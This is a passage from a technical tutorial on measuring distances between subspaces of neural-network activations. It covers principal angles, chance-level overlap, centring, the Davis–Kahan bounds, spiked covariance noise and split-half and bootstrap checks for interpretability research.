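When a principal angle is 90 degrees, there is more than one shortest path between the subspaces, because the vector p can turn towards q or −q over the same distance. Bendokat and colleagues show that one right angle produces exactly two shortest paths, and that two or more produce infinitely many. The distance is still well defined, but there is no unique midpoint, which is a problem for researchers who want to average two estimates.

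The geodesic distance can also serve as a training objective. In *Subspace Representation Learning for Sparse Linear Arrays*, Chen and Rao (2024) trained a neural network to take the readings of a sensor array and estimate the subspace that the incoming signals occupy. One of their loss functions is the geodesic distance between the subspace the network estimates and the correct one. Every basis of the correct subspace gets the same loss, so the network can output any of them, and they argue that this makes subspaces easier to learn than covariance matrices. The subspace approach also gave better results in their simulations.

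### Other ways to combine the angles

Researchers often use sines or cosines in place of the angles themselves. The *chordal distance* is

$$d_c = \sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1 + \dots + \sin^2\theta_k} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\lVert P - Q\rVert_F ,$$

where P and Q are the two projectors and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It measures the straight line between the projectors, while the geodesic follows the curved surface on which all projectors lie. The *overlap* is the mean squared cosine:

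$$\text{overlap} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\cos^2\theta_i = \frac1k\,\mathrm{tr}(PQ) = \frac1k\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2 = 1 - \frac{d_c^2}{k}.$$

The overlap is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV divided by k, so computing it doesn't require an SVD. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. In the example, the squared entries in each table of dot products sum to 1, so the overlap is 0.5 and the chordal distance is 1 in both cases.

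Overlap is the average squared length of the projection of a random unit vector from one subspace onto the other. When each subspace is the span of k neurons, the overlap is the fraction of neurons the two sets share.

Some measures depend mainly on the direction in which the two subspaces are least aligned. These include the largest principal angle, θₖ, and its sine, sin θₖ, which is called the *projection distance*. The *Fubini–Study distance* is the arccosine of the product of the cosines of all the principal angles. The table below gives the values for the example and for two invented pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces.

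| Measure | Angles of 30° and 60° | Fifteen angles of 0°, one of 90° | Sixteen angles of 22.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic distance | 1.17 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Chordal distance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Largest angle (radians) | 1.05 | 1.57 | 0.39 |
| Projection distance | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Fubini–Study distance | 1.12 | 1.57 | 1.29 |

The two 16-dimensional pairs have the same geodesic distance, but in the first pair the estimated subspaces share fifteen dimensions and are at a right angle in the last, while in the second they differ somewhat in every direction. The first pair is closer by overlap and chordal distance, because a right angle adds only 1 to the squared chordal distance but 2.47 to the squared geodesic distance. That single right angle also puts the largest angle, the projection distance and the Fubini–Study distance at their maximum for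 the first pair.

That sensitivity is sometimes useful. A researcher who plans to delete a concept by removing a subspace should care about the one direction that the estimate misses, and an overlap of 0.94 doesn't reveal it. Overlap also changes slowly when the angles are small, and is still 0.97 when all of them are 10 degrees.

The *mean principal angle* is another option. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses it to compare the leading directions of gradient matrices, which describe how training changes a layer's weights. A mean of 45 degrees can come from two angles of 45 degrees, or from one of 0 and one of 90, so the mean, like any other single summary, doesn't show how the angles are distributed. An SVD returns all k angles, so they can be plotted without further computation.

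### The chance level

Two unrelated subspaces rarely have an overlap of exactly zero. The expected value for random subspaces follows from a short symmetry argument. Let P be a fixed projector of rank k, and let Q be the projector onto a k-dimensional subspace drawn uniformly at random. The average of Q over many draws can't favour any direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The trace of Q is always k and the trace of cI is cd, so c = k/d. Therefore

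$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac1k\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(P\cdot\frac kd I\right) = \frac1k\cdot\frac kd\cdot k = \frac kd .$$

With k = 16 and d = 4,096, the chance level of overlap is 0.004, and the standard deviation between random pairs is only about 0.0003. The geodesic distance for such pairs is about 6.1, which is 97% of the maximum of 6.28. Unrelated subspaces are this far apart because almost all directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If all the angles are equal, a distance of 5.5 corresponds to an overlap of 0.04, nearly ten times the chance level, even though 5.5 is also close to the maximum.

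The chance level can be higher. Some of the subspaces that Huang and Hahn found in GPT-2 Small have 128 of the model's 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size overlap by 0.17 on average.

Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, tested how several measures behave on random pairs. They were interested in the space of a network's weights, not its activations. One of their subspaces was the span of the k largest weights. The other was the span of the k directions in which the training loss curves most strongly, which are the leading eigenvectors of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Before comparing these, they drew 50 random pairs of subspaces for each of many combinations of k and d. They rescaled every measure so that 1 means identical and 0 means as far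 apart as possible. With d = 2,048, the averages were:

| k/d | Overlap | Geodesic | Projection | Fubini–Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.365 | 0 | 0 |

The projection and Fubini–Study distances *collapse*, meaning that they are close to their maximum for practically every random pair of subspaces. The projection distance depends only on the largest angle between the two subspaces, and when there are many angles, at least one is close to 90 degrees. The Fubini–Study distance is computed from the product of the angles' cosines, and a product of hundreds of numbers below 1 is almost zero.

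The collapsing measures, which are always at their maximum for unrelated subspaces, can also miss similarity between related ones. In a trained network with 7,030 weights, overlap and geodesic distance both showed a clear similarity between the large weights and the Hessian directions, but the collapsing measures stayed effectively at their maximum distance. Fernandez and colleagues recommend overlap, mainly because its chance level is exactly k/d and doesn't have to be simulated.

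They also applied it to larger networks. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights, the overlap was up to about 1,000 times the chance level. This is strong evidence that the two subspaces are related, but not that they are similar. They used at most k = 1,500, so the chance level was at most 0.00013 and the overlap was still only about 0.13 or less. For 16-dimensional subspaces with d = 4,096, a single shared direction is enough to bring the overlap to 16 times the chance level. The overlap itself should therefore be reported along with its ratio to chance.

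The k/d baseline has a more serious weakness when both subspaces come from activations, because its derivation assumes that at least one of them is equally likely to point in any direction. Fernandez and colleagues found that k/d predicted the overlap well when they compared real Hessian eigenspaces with random sets of weights. But activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and any method that follows variance will repeatedly pick out those directions. If a layer's activations effectively occupy 200 of its 4,096 dimensions, two random 16-dimensional subspaces within that region overlap by 0.08, about 20 times k/d. An overlap of 0.08 between the subspaces for two concepts would then not be evidence that the concepts are related. A stricter baseline applies the same method to the same activations with shuffled labels, which shows how much overlap results from the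 distribution of the activations alone.

### Subspaces of different dimensions

Even with the same data, the overlap depends on k. If two estimates agree perfectly on their two leading directions and are unrelated after that, then with d = 4,096 their overlap is 1 at k = 2 and about 0.13 at k = 16. Both values are correct, but a paper that gives only one can make the same result look like a success or a failure. A curve of overlap against k, with k/d drawn beside it, shows where the agreement ends. The choice of k is especially arbitrary if the eigenvalues on either side of the cut are nearly equal (a small *eigengap*).

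Geodesic distances for different k are even harder to compare because the maximum grows with √k. Dividing by the maximum doesn't make them comparable. In the random pairs above, the rescaled geodesic similarity rises from 0.05 to 0.37 as k/d increases from 0.01 to 0.4, although the subspaces are equally unrelated.

The two subspaces may also have different dimensions, for instance if one method returns 5 directions and another 16. The SVD still works, but UᵀV is now a 5 × 16 table and has only five singular values. For a k-dimensional subspace and a larger l-dimensional one, Ye and Lim consider two ways of making the dimensions equal. One can look inside the larger subspace for the k-dimensional subspace nearest to the smaller one. Alternatively, one can look among all l-dimensional subspaces that contain the smaller one for the nearest to the larger. They prove that both give the same distance,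 which is

$$\sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2}.$$

The vectors q₁, …, qₖ span the part of the larger subspace that lies closest to the smaller one, and the remaining l − k dimensions do not affect the distance.

This distance is zero whenever one subspace contains the other. It is therefore not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, since a line has distance zero from every plane that contains it, although those planes are at a positive distance from each other. Ye and Lim also construct a proper metric, which, as Bendokat and colleagues summarise it, counts each missing angle as π/2:

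$$\sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2 + (l-k)\,\frac{\pi^2}{4}} .$$

For a 5-dimensional subspace inside a 16-dimensional one, the containment distance is 0 and the metric is 5.21. The containment distance is the right choice for testing whether a few sparse autoencoder directions lie within a PCA subspace. If each subspace is supposed to describe the same concept completely, the extra dimensions are errors, and the metric counts them. Enlarging the bigger subspace can make the containment distance small, and the distance reaches zero at the latest when that subspace fills the whole space (l = d).

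Overlap requires a similar choice about which dimension to divide by. The expected value of tr(PQ) for random subspaces is kl/d. Dividing tr(PQ) by the smaller dimension k gives an overlap of 1 when the larger subspace contains the smaller, and a chance level of l/d. Dividing by l gives an overlap of at most k/l and a chance level of k/d. For subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the chance levels are 0.0039 and 0.0012, respectively, so readers need to know the divisor to interpret a reported overlap.

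### Centring and the choice of inner product

A linear subspace passes through the origin, but the mean of a set of activations usually lies elsewhere. PCA normally subtracts this mean first, and analyses that skip this step can get very different angles between subspaces. Suppose film reviews produce the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and news reports produce (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Without centring, the leading direction is (1, 0, 0) for both, so the angle between them is zero. After subtracting the mean of each set, (10, 0, 0), the leading directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular.

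The perfect match before centring reflected only the average activation, which the two kinds of text share. In higher dimensions, a strong common mean produces one nearly zero angle, which adds about 1/k to the overlap. At k = 4 and d = 4,096, this adds 0.25, compared with a chance level of 0.001. When the two data sets have different means, subtracting each data set's own mean also removes the difference between the means, which may be what the researcher is looking for. Subtracting a joint mean keeps that difference.

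Angles also depend on the *inner product*, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product gives one unit the same length along every neuron's axis. In two dimensions, the lines through (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of √3 moves these points to (1.73, 1) and (1.73, −1), and the angle between the lines becomes 60 degrees. The inner product 3x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ gives the same angle without moving the points.

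Such a stretch can occur without changing a network's outputs, for example when a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10. The neuron's activations become ten times as large, which changes the angles between subspaces and probably makes the leading principal components depend more on that neuron.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch raised this problem for language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product between its final activation and a vector for that token. If one multiplies all final activations by an invertible matrix A and all token vectors by the transpose of A⁻¹, every score remains the same. The model's outputs therefore can't determine which angles are the right ones. Park and colleagues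 propose a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of a person it mentions, are perpendicular. For two directions u and v in the space of token vectors, they estimate it as

$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top C^{-1} v,$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This gives less weight to directions along which token vectors vary a lot.

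To compute principal angles under an inner product uᵀMv, one multiplies both bases by the square root of M, makes each orthonormal again, and continues with the SVD. Whether this helps depends on why M was chosen. An inverse covariance, for example, enlarges directions with little variance, some of which may be mostly noise. Zero angles, and therefore exact intersection and containment, don't depend on the inner product, because two subspaces that share a direction still share it after the same invertible linear transformation is applied to both.

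Each of these calculations also assumes that both subspaces lie in the same coordinates, which separately trained networks don't share.

### Rounding errors in small angles

The formula θ = arccos σ is inaccurate when two subspaces nearly coincide. Near zero, cos θ is approximately 1 − θ²/2, so the cosine barely changes with the angle. An error of ε in a cosine close to 1 can therefore become an error of about √(2ε) in the angle. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the smallest nonzero angle the formula can return is about 0.00035 radians. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, and the smallest nonzero angle is about 5 degrees. Rounding can also push a singular value slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined and the program fails.

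The sine changes quickly near zero, so small angles can be computed accurately from it. The matrix V − U(UᵀV) is the part of V that lies outside the first subspace, and its singular values are the sines of the principal angles. The algorithm that Bendokat and colleagues recommend for finding the shortest path uses the arcsine to recover the angles from these values. The arcsine is inaccurate near 90 degrees, so the standard function in SciPy, a Python library, uses sines for angles below 45 degrees and cosines for the rest. Computing overlap requires neither the arcsine nor the arccosine, but the bases should still be orthonormal to high precision, so it is safer to convert 16-bit activations to higher precision before extracting a basis.

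### Averaging several estimates

Ten samples give ten estimates of a subspace, which we may want to average. Averaging their basis vectors doesn't work, even for lines. For example, a program may return the vectors (1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87) for two lines in the plane at 0 and 60 degrees, because the sign of a basis vector is arbitrary. The average of these vectors is (0.25, −0.43), which points along the line at −60 degrees, perpendicular to the sensible average, the line at 30 degrees.

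Projectors have no sign or basis to choose, so they can be averaged directly. Given projectors P₁, …, Pₙ, compute

$$\bar P = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n P_j$$

and take the span of the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. For any candidate subspace with projector Q, the average overlap with the n estimates is tr(P̄Q)/k, and the leading eigenvectors make this as large as possible. They also minimise the sum of squared chordal distances. There is no need to build a d × d matrix. Placing all the bases side by side in one matrix with nk columns and computing its SVD gives the same eigenvectors, and the squared singular values divided by n are the eigenvalues.

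For the planes with principal angles of 30 and 60 degrees, the eigenvalues of the mean projector are 0.93, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.07. The two leading eigenvectors span the plane halfway along the geodesic, which is tilted by 15 and 30 degrees from each of the original planes. The mean projector gives the geodesic midpoint in this way for any two subspaces with no principal angle of 90 degrees. With three or more estimates, the mean projector and an average based on geodesic distances generally give slightly different subspaces.

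The eigenvalues are often more informative than the average. Each lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to k. A direction that lies in every estimate has an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction that lies in only one of ten estimates and is perpendicular to the other nine has an eigenvalue of 0.1. If 16-dimensional estimates produce five eigenvalues near 1 and the rest are small, the estimates share about five dimensions, and the other eleven should probably be left out of the result. The method returns a k-dimensional subspace even if the estimates have nothing in common. Ten mutually perpendicular estimates give 10k eigenvalues of 0.1, so the choice of k leading eigenvectors is arbitrary.

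## Why subspace estimates vary from sample to sample

The subspace that PCA extracts from a sample of activations depends on which activations are in the sample, so a second sample gives a slightly different subspace, or a very different one. Let C be the covariance matrix of activations over all the text a researcher could have sampled, and Ĉ the covariance matrix of the n activations in the sample. The researcher wants the leading eigenvectors of C but can compute only those of Ĉ. The distance between the two sets depends mainly on the size of the error Ĉ − C and on the spacing of the eigenvalues.

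### The Davis–Kahan bound

In 1970 Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved a limit on how far a subspace can turn when its matrix changes. The form that statisticians usually quote mixes eigenvalues of C with eigenvalues of Ĉ, so using it requires a separate argument about the sample eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed that requirement. They also found papers that had already been using a version without it, and without justification. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of C, and let θ₁, …, θₖ be the principal angles between the top-k subspaces of C and Ĉ. Then

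$$\sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1 + \dots + \sin^2\theta_k}\ \le\ \frac{2\,\min\!\big(\sqrt{k}\,\lVert \hat C - C\rVert_{\mathrm{op}},\ \lVert \hat C - C\rVert_F\big)}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}} .$$

The left side is the chordal distance. The numerator uses the smaller of two measures of the covariance error. The *operator norm* (subscript "op") is the largest error in the variance along any single direction. The Frobenius norm (subscript F) combines the errors over all directions and can be far larger. For example, if d = 4,096 and every eigenvalue of the error matrix is ±0.1, the Frobenius norm is 6.4, but √k times the operator norm is only 0.4 for k = 16. The denominator is the eigengap. For a block of eigenvectors that doesn't start with the largest eigenvalue, it is the smaller of the gaps at the two ends of the block.

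Only the gap at the cut matters, and a first-order approximation shows why. A small error E = Ĉ − C turns the eigenvector vᵢ towards vⱼ by an angle of about

$$\frac{v_j^\top E\, v_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}$$

radians. Two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues therefore mix easily. If both belong to the top k, the mixing changes the basis and leaves the subspace where it was.

If a covariance matrix has eigenvalues 10, 9 and 1, and the error has operator norm 0.5, the bound for the top direction alone is 2 × 0.5 / (10 − 9) = 1.0. This is vacuous, because no sine exceeds 1. For the plane of the top two directions, the bound is 2 × √2 × 0.5 / (9 − 1) = 0.18. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) restates a version for the largest principal angle that omits the factor √k. That version gives sin θ₂ ≤ 0.125, so the angle is at most about 7 degrees.

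The top direction can be that unstable. If the error lowers the first variance from 10 to 9.5 and raises the second from 9 to 9.5, every direction in the plane is an equally good first eigenvector. A slightly larger error of this kind swaps the two directions, so the estimated top direction is perpendicular to the true one. Neither error moves the plane. To tilt it, an error has to link a direction in the plane with one outside it. An error of 0.5 in the covariance between the second and third directions tilts the plane by 3.6 degrees, half of what the bound for the largest angle allows.

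Some subspaces come from a matrix that isn't symmetric, such as a table of activations or a layer's weights, and then the relevant vectors are singular vectors. Per-Åke Wedin proved the corresponding theorem in 1972. In the version that Yu and colleagues derived, with A for the true matrix, Â for the estimate and σᵢ for the singular values of A, the chordal distance is at most

$$\frac{2\,\big(2\sigma_1 + \lVert \hat A - A\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}\big)\,\min\!\big(\sqrt{k}\,\lVert \hat A - A\rVert_{\mathrm{op}},\ \lVert \hat A - A\rVert_F\big)}{\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_{k+1}^2} .$$

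The squares appear because the singular vectors of A are eigenvectors of AᵀA, whose eigenvalues are σᵢ². Forming AᵀA also magnifies the error in A, which explains the extra factor in the numerator.

Wang, Cottrell and Wei (2026) illustrate the role of the eigengap with a simulation in *Data-Adaptive Grassmann Manifold Representations for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment*. Their method compares gene activity across tissue sections by fitting a subspace to the neighbourhood of each spot. In the simulation, they drew 500 samples in 30 dimensions from covariance matrices with eigengaps of 0.32, 1.98 and 7.76, added increasing amounts of noise, and measured how far the top three-dimensional subspace moved. When they plotted this movement against the noise level divided by the eigengap, the three curves scaled similarly, as the theorem predicts.

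A small error bound is good evidence that a subspace estimate is stable, but an estimate can also be stable when the bound is large. Hu, Han and Yang (2026), in *Geometric Fluctuations of the $\sin\Theta$ Distance in High-Dimensional Principal Subspace Estimation*, estimated a 20-dimensional subspace from 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions. They raised the first 19 eigenvalues to as much as four times the twentieth and kept the gap between the twentieth and twenty-first fixed. Two bounds of the Davis–Kahan type rose past 20, the largest value that the squared distance can take, while the actual error fell. Directions with larger variance are easier to estimate, but larger variances also come with larger absolute errors in Ĉ, and the bounds reflect only the larger errors.

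### Noise in thousands of dimensions

The bound also leaves open how large the covariance error will be. In thousands of dimensions it can be enormous, even when the estimate of each single entry is fairly good. The standard model for studying this is the *spiked covariance model*, in which a few directions carry signal and noise of equal variance fills the rest. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits Iain Johnstone with the model. With one signal direction, an activation is

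$$h = u\,\sqrt{s}\,v + \xi ,$$

where v is a unit vector, u is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, s is the strength of the signal, and ξ is noise with variance 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of C are s + 1 along v and 1 everywhere else.

PCA looks for the direction with the most variance in the sample. Any given noise direction is unlikely to look special by chance, but there are thousands to search, and the best of them can beat the signal. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found in 2005 that this happens at a sharp threshold as n and d grow together. For the eigenvector, Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, gives a formula for the angle θ between the estimated direction and v. Debashis Paul independently took a similar approach at around the same time. In the notation used here,

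$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{s^2 n/d - 1}{s^2 n/d + s} \quad\text{if } n \ge \frac{d}{s^2}, \qquad \cos^2\theta = 0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

With d = 4,096 and s = 5, the threshold is 4,096/25, or about 164 samples. For n = 512, s²n/d is 3.125, so cos²θ = 2.125/8.125 = 0.26 and θ is about 59 degrees. For n = 8,192, s²n/d is 50, so cos²θ = 49/55 = 0.89 and θ is about 19 degrees.

| Samples n | Estimate to true direction | Between two independent estimates | Largest sample eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue from noise alone |
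|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 90° | 90° | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| 512 | 59° | 75° | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| 2,048 | 36° | 49° | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| 8,192 | 19° | 27° | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 65,536 | 7° | 10° | 6.1 | 1.6 |

These are large errors for a signal with six times the variance of any other direction. Most of the error consists of tiny components along the other 4,095 directions. When the noise is weak, each component is typically about 1/√(sn) of the component along v, so tan²θ is roughly d/(sn). For n = 8,192 this gives 18 degrees, which is close to the exact answer. Halving a small angle therefore takes about four times as many samples.

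The third column follows from the same picture. Write two estimates from separate samples as

$$\hat v_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, r_1, \qquad \hat v_2 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, r_2 ,$$

with signs chosen so that both point towards v. The unit vectors r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular to v and come from independent noise, so in high dimensions they are also nearly perpendicular to each other. The dot product of the two estimates is therefore about cos²θ, which is smaller than cos θ. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) describes the estimated eigenvector as lying on a cone around the true one, and two random points on a cone in thousands of dimensions lie further from each other than from its axis. For small angles the ratio is √2.

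An angle of 27 degrees between two runs therefore doesn't mean that each run has an error of 27 degrees. Averaging also reduces the error more than the disagreement might suggest. Sixteen estimates from 512 samples each all have errors of 59 degrees, but the leading eigenvector of their mean projector has an error of only about 23 degrees, close to the 19 degrees from pooling all 8,192 samples.

The last two columns of the table show that sample eigenvalues are a poor guide to the true values, which are 6 and 1. With 512 samples, pure noise produces an eigenvalue of 14.7, so a scree plot (the eigenvalues in descending order) would slope downwards as if a signal were present. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) describes how noise spreads equal eigenvalues over a wide interval and pushes the leading ones upwards. Using sample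 eigenvalues in the Davis–Kahan bound can therefore give a misleading eigengap. Even with the true gap of 5, the bound isn't much help here. For n = 8,192, noise makes the operator norm of the error at least 1.9, so the bound is at least 0.77 and would permit an angle of 50 degrees.

With several signals of different strengths, the formula applies to each separately. At n = 8,192 the threshold for s is √(d/n) = 0.71, so if a second signal has strength 0.6, a two-dimensional estimate contains one fairly accurate direction and one essentially random one. Signals of nearly equal strength have to be treated as a block, for the same reason as the eigenvalues 10 and 9, and *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (2014) groups them this way.

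Nadler shows that the threshold is not exact for real samples, which are finite. Near it, there can be a sudden "loss of tracking", in which the signal's eigenvalue and the largest noise eigenvalue change places and the first principal component jumps to a random direction. Two samples of the same size can then give different estimates, one close to the formula's prediction and the other unrelated to the signal.

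*Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone and Lu, 2009) proves that PCA's estimate of the leading direction converges to the true direction only if d/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, goes to zero. Johnstone and Lu therefore reduce d before running PCA. They choose a basis in which the signal has few large coordinates and keep only the coordinates with the most variance. In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 1,024 samples, this kept 372 coordinates and cut the average squared error by a factor of about 13. MLP neurons might provide a suitable basis, but there is little reason to expect the residual stream's coordinates to do so.

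### Counting independent samples

In these formulas, n is the number of independent observations. A language model produces one activation per token, so 16 prompts of 512 tokens yield 8,192 activations, but these aren't independent. Tokens in the same prompt share a topic, a style and often whole phrases, so their activations share a component that doesn't average out however long the prompt is.

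Even a small amount of noise shared by the tokens of a prompt can ruin the estimate. Suppose that one tenth of the noise variance in the example above comes from an offset common to all tokens of a prompt, and the rest is independent for each token. An offset with variance 0.1 in each of 4,096 dimensions has a squared length of about 410. With 16 prompts, each offset adds 410/16, or about 26, to the sample variance along its own direction. After centring, there are 15 such directions, all with far more variance than the signal. The first 15 principal components then describe these particular prompts, and 16 new prompts would produce 15 unrelated components. With one token from each of 8,192 prompts, the error would return to 19 degrees.

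The safest value for n is the number of prompts, or the number of templates if the researcher generated many prompts from a few templates. This is too low for information that changes from token to token, such as the character count that Claude represents, because a single prompt contains many values of it. Subtracting each prompt's mean activation removes the offset that its tokens share, but it also removes anything the model represents constantly across the prompt, which may include the concept under study.

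### When the data choose k

Many analyses set k to the number of principal components needed to reach a certain share of the variance, often 90%. If seven components reach 90.1% in one sample and 89.9% in the next, k is 7 the first time and 8 the second. Under the metric that counts a missing angle as π/2, this change in k adds a right angle to the comparison even if the other seven angles are zero.

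A variance cutoff also depends on the sample size. In the spiked example, the true covariance has a total variance of 4,101, and it takes 3,686 directions to reach 90% of it. A centred sample of 512 activations has variance in at most 511 directions, so the same cutoff gives a k below 511. Neither value reflects the fact that only one direction carries the signal.

Wang and colleagues chose the smallest rank k whose share of the variance, averaged over all spots in a data set, passes a threshold. Averaging keeps k the same from one spot to the next. They warn that a larger rank can bring in weak directions and make the subspace less stable. However, the threshold doesn't take the eigengap into account, so the cutoff may well fall between two nearly equal eigenvalues.

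Another rule, from random matrix theory, is to keep only the eigenvalues above the largest one that noise would produce. For noise of variance 1 this limit is (1 + √(d/n))², the last column of the table. In the spiked example with 512 samples, the rule keeps exactly one direction, but its eigenvalue of 15.6 is close to the limit of 14.7, a narrow margin for a finite sample. The rule's weakness is that it assumes equal noise in every direction, which isn't true of activations.

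Whatever rule they use to choose the dimension k, researchers can compare samples in two sound ways. They can choose k on one set of prompts and keep it fixed for the others, which isolates how much the subspace moves. Or they can choose k again for each sample and report how k varies, which tests the procedure as others would use it.

### Split halves and the bootstrap

A *split-half check* divides the sample into two random halves, runs the whole analysis on each, and compares the resulting subspaces. Since the halves have no prompts in common, their disagreement reflects real sampling error. The disagreement overstates the error of the full sample because each half has only n/2 observations and because two estimates differ more from each other than from the truth. In the example with 8,192 independent samples, the two half-sample estimates would be 37 degrees apart and each would be 27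 degrees from the true direction, while the full-sample estimate would be 19 degrees from it.

For a single direction, the square root of the cosine between the two halves' estimates approximates the cosine between each estimate and the true direction. Here the cosine between the halves is 0.8, and √0.8 = 0.89 corresponds to the 27 degrees. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, derived much more general formulas for the overlaps between eigenvectors of two noisy matrices. The formulas use only quantities measurable from the data, so a researcher could in principle compare an observed overlap with the overlap expected from noise.

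The sample has to be split by prompt, not by token. In the earlier example of 16 prompts with shared offsets, if each half of the sample gets a random half of the tokens from every prompt, both halves contain the same 16 offsets, and their 15-dimensional subspaces have an overlap of about 0.93. Subspaces from two different sets of 16 prompts would have an overlap close to the chance level of 0.004. Splitting by token therefore makes a result that fails to replicate on new prompts look as if it had replicated. Repeating the check with several random splits helps guard against a single lucky split, but these splits reuse the same data, so they aren't independent replications.

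The *bootstrap* draws n observations with replacement from the sample of n, repeats the analysis, and does this hundreds of times. The spread of the results estimates how much a new sample would change them. This works well with few dimensions and many observations. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, tested it on the largest sample eigenvalue when d/n isn't small, and most of their results were negative. With 1,000 normally distributed observations and no signal, the bootstrap overestimated the eigenvalue's variance fourfold at d/n = 0.1 and up to sixtyfold at d/n = 0.5. For a signal three times as strong as the threshold, it still gave 2.2 times the true variance at d/n = 0.5. Its estimate of the eigenvalue's upward bias was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

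Results were worse for data in which a random factor scales each whole observation, so that a few very long vectors dominate the covariance. With d/n = 0.5 and no signal, the largest sample eigenvalue exceeded the true value of 1 by 1.88 for normal data and by 14.93 for the scaled data. Activation lengths also vary, as Huang and Hahn saw at GPT-2's end-of-text marker, so the scaled data probably resemble language model activations more closely than the normal data do.

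The bootstrap does work for a few eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (Yao and Lopes, 2021) shows that the bootstrap's error shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like the effective rank divided by √n. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the spiked example it is 4,101/6, or about 680, so n would have to be well above 460,000 for this result to guarantee anything. With a signal strength of 4,096 instead of 5, the effective rank would be about 2, and a few thousand samples might be enough.

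Both papers study eigenvalues, so they give reason for caution about subspaces but don't measure the problem there. The bootstrap has another limitation that applies directly to subspaces. Its estimates scatter around the subspace estimated from the original sample, because every resample draws on the same observations. If that subspace reflects the quirks of 16 prompts, resampling tokens will produce subspaces that reflect them too. Resampling whole prompts reduces this problem, but no resample can contain a kind of text that the original sample lacks.

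### Stable but wrong

A program that ignores its input and always returns the first 16 neurons would pass every one of these checks with an overlap of 1. Real methods can also be consistent but wrong, in less obvious ways. Suppose the activations in the spiked example also vary along a direction unrelated to the concept, with a variance of 8, while the concept direction has a variance of 6. With enough data, the first principal component converges to the unrelated direction, so all runs agree with each other but are 90 degrees from the concept direction. The Davis–Kahan bound still goes to zero, because the eigengap stays at 2 while the covariance error shrinks. The theorem bounds the distance to the top eigenvector of C, which here is the unrelated direction.

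Labeling the data doesn't prevent this. Suppose a researcher estimates a sentiment direction from the mean difference between positive and negative film reviews, and the positive ones also tend to be longer. If the network represents sentiment and length in perpendicular directions and the two differences are equally large, the estimate converges to a line 45 degrees from the sentiment direction. A larger sample from the same source only makes the researcher more confident in that line. Averaging won't help either, because every estimate has the same error. Averaging sixteen estimates reduced the error from 59 degrees to 23 in the earlier example because their errors pointed in unrelated directions.

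Researchers can check for this by varying whatever the runs have in common. For the film reviews, a researcher could match the two classes for length or repeat the analysis on short product reviews. If the subspace stays the same, length probably did not bias the first estimate. If it changes, the researcher has to work out whether the first estimate was biased or the network represents sentiment differently in the new texts.

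A researcher can test the extraction method by adding a random amount of a known direction to each real activation, with a strength similar to that of the suspected signal, and checking whether the method recovers it. Because the activations are real, the test includes the uneven noise and the dependence between tokens that the spiked model leaves out. A method that can't find an added direction with 500 prompts is unlikely to find a natural one of the same strength. Success is weaker evidence, because the added direction lacks the correlations with topic and length that a concept has in real text.

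## Comparing layers of one network and tasks in one brain

Principal angles are meaningful only if each coordinate stands for the same thing in both subspaces. Studies of a single network or brain usually get this correspondence for free:

| Comparison | One coordinate is | Why the coordinates correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of a language model | One entry of the residual stream | Each layer adds to the same vector |
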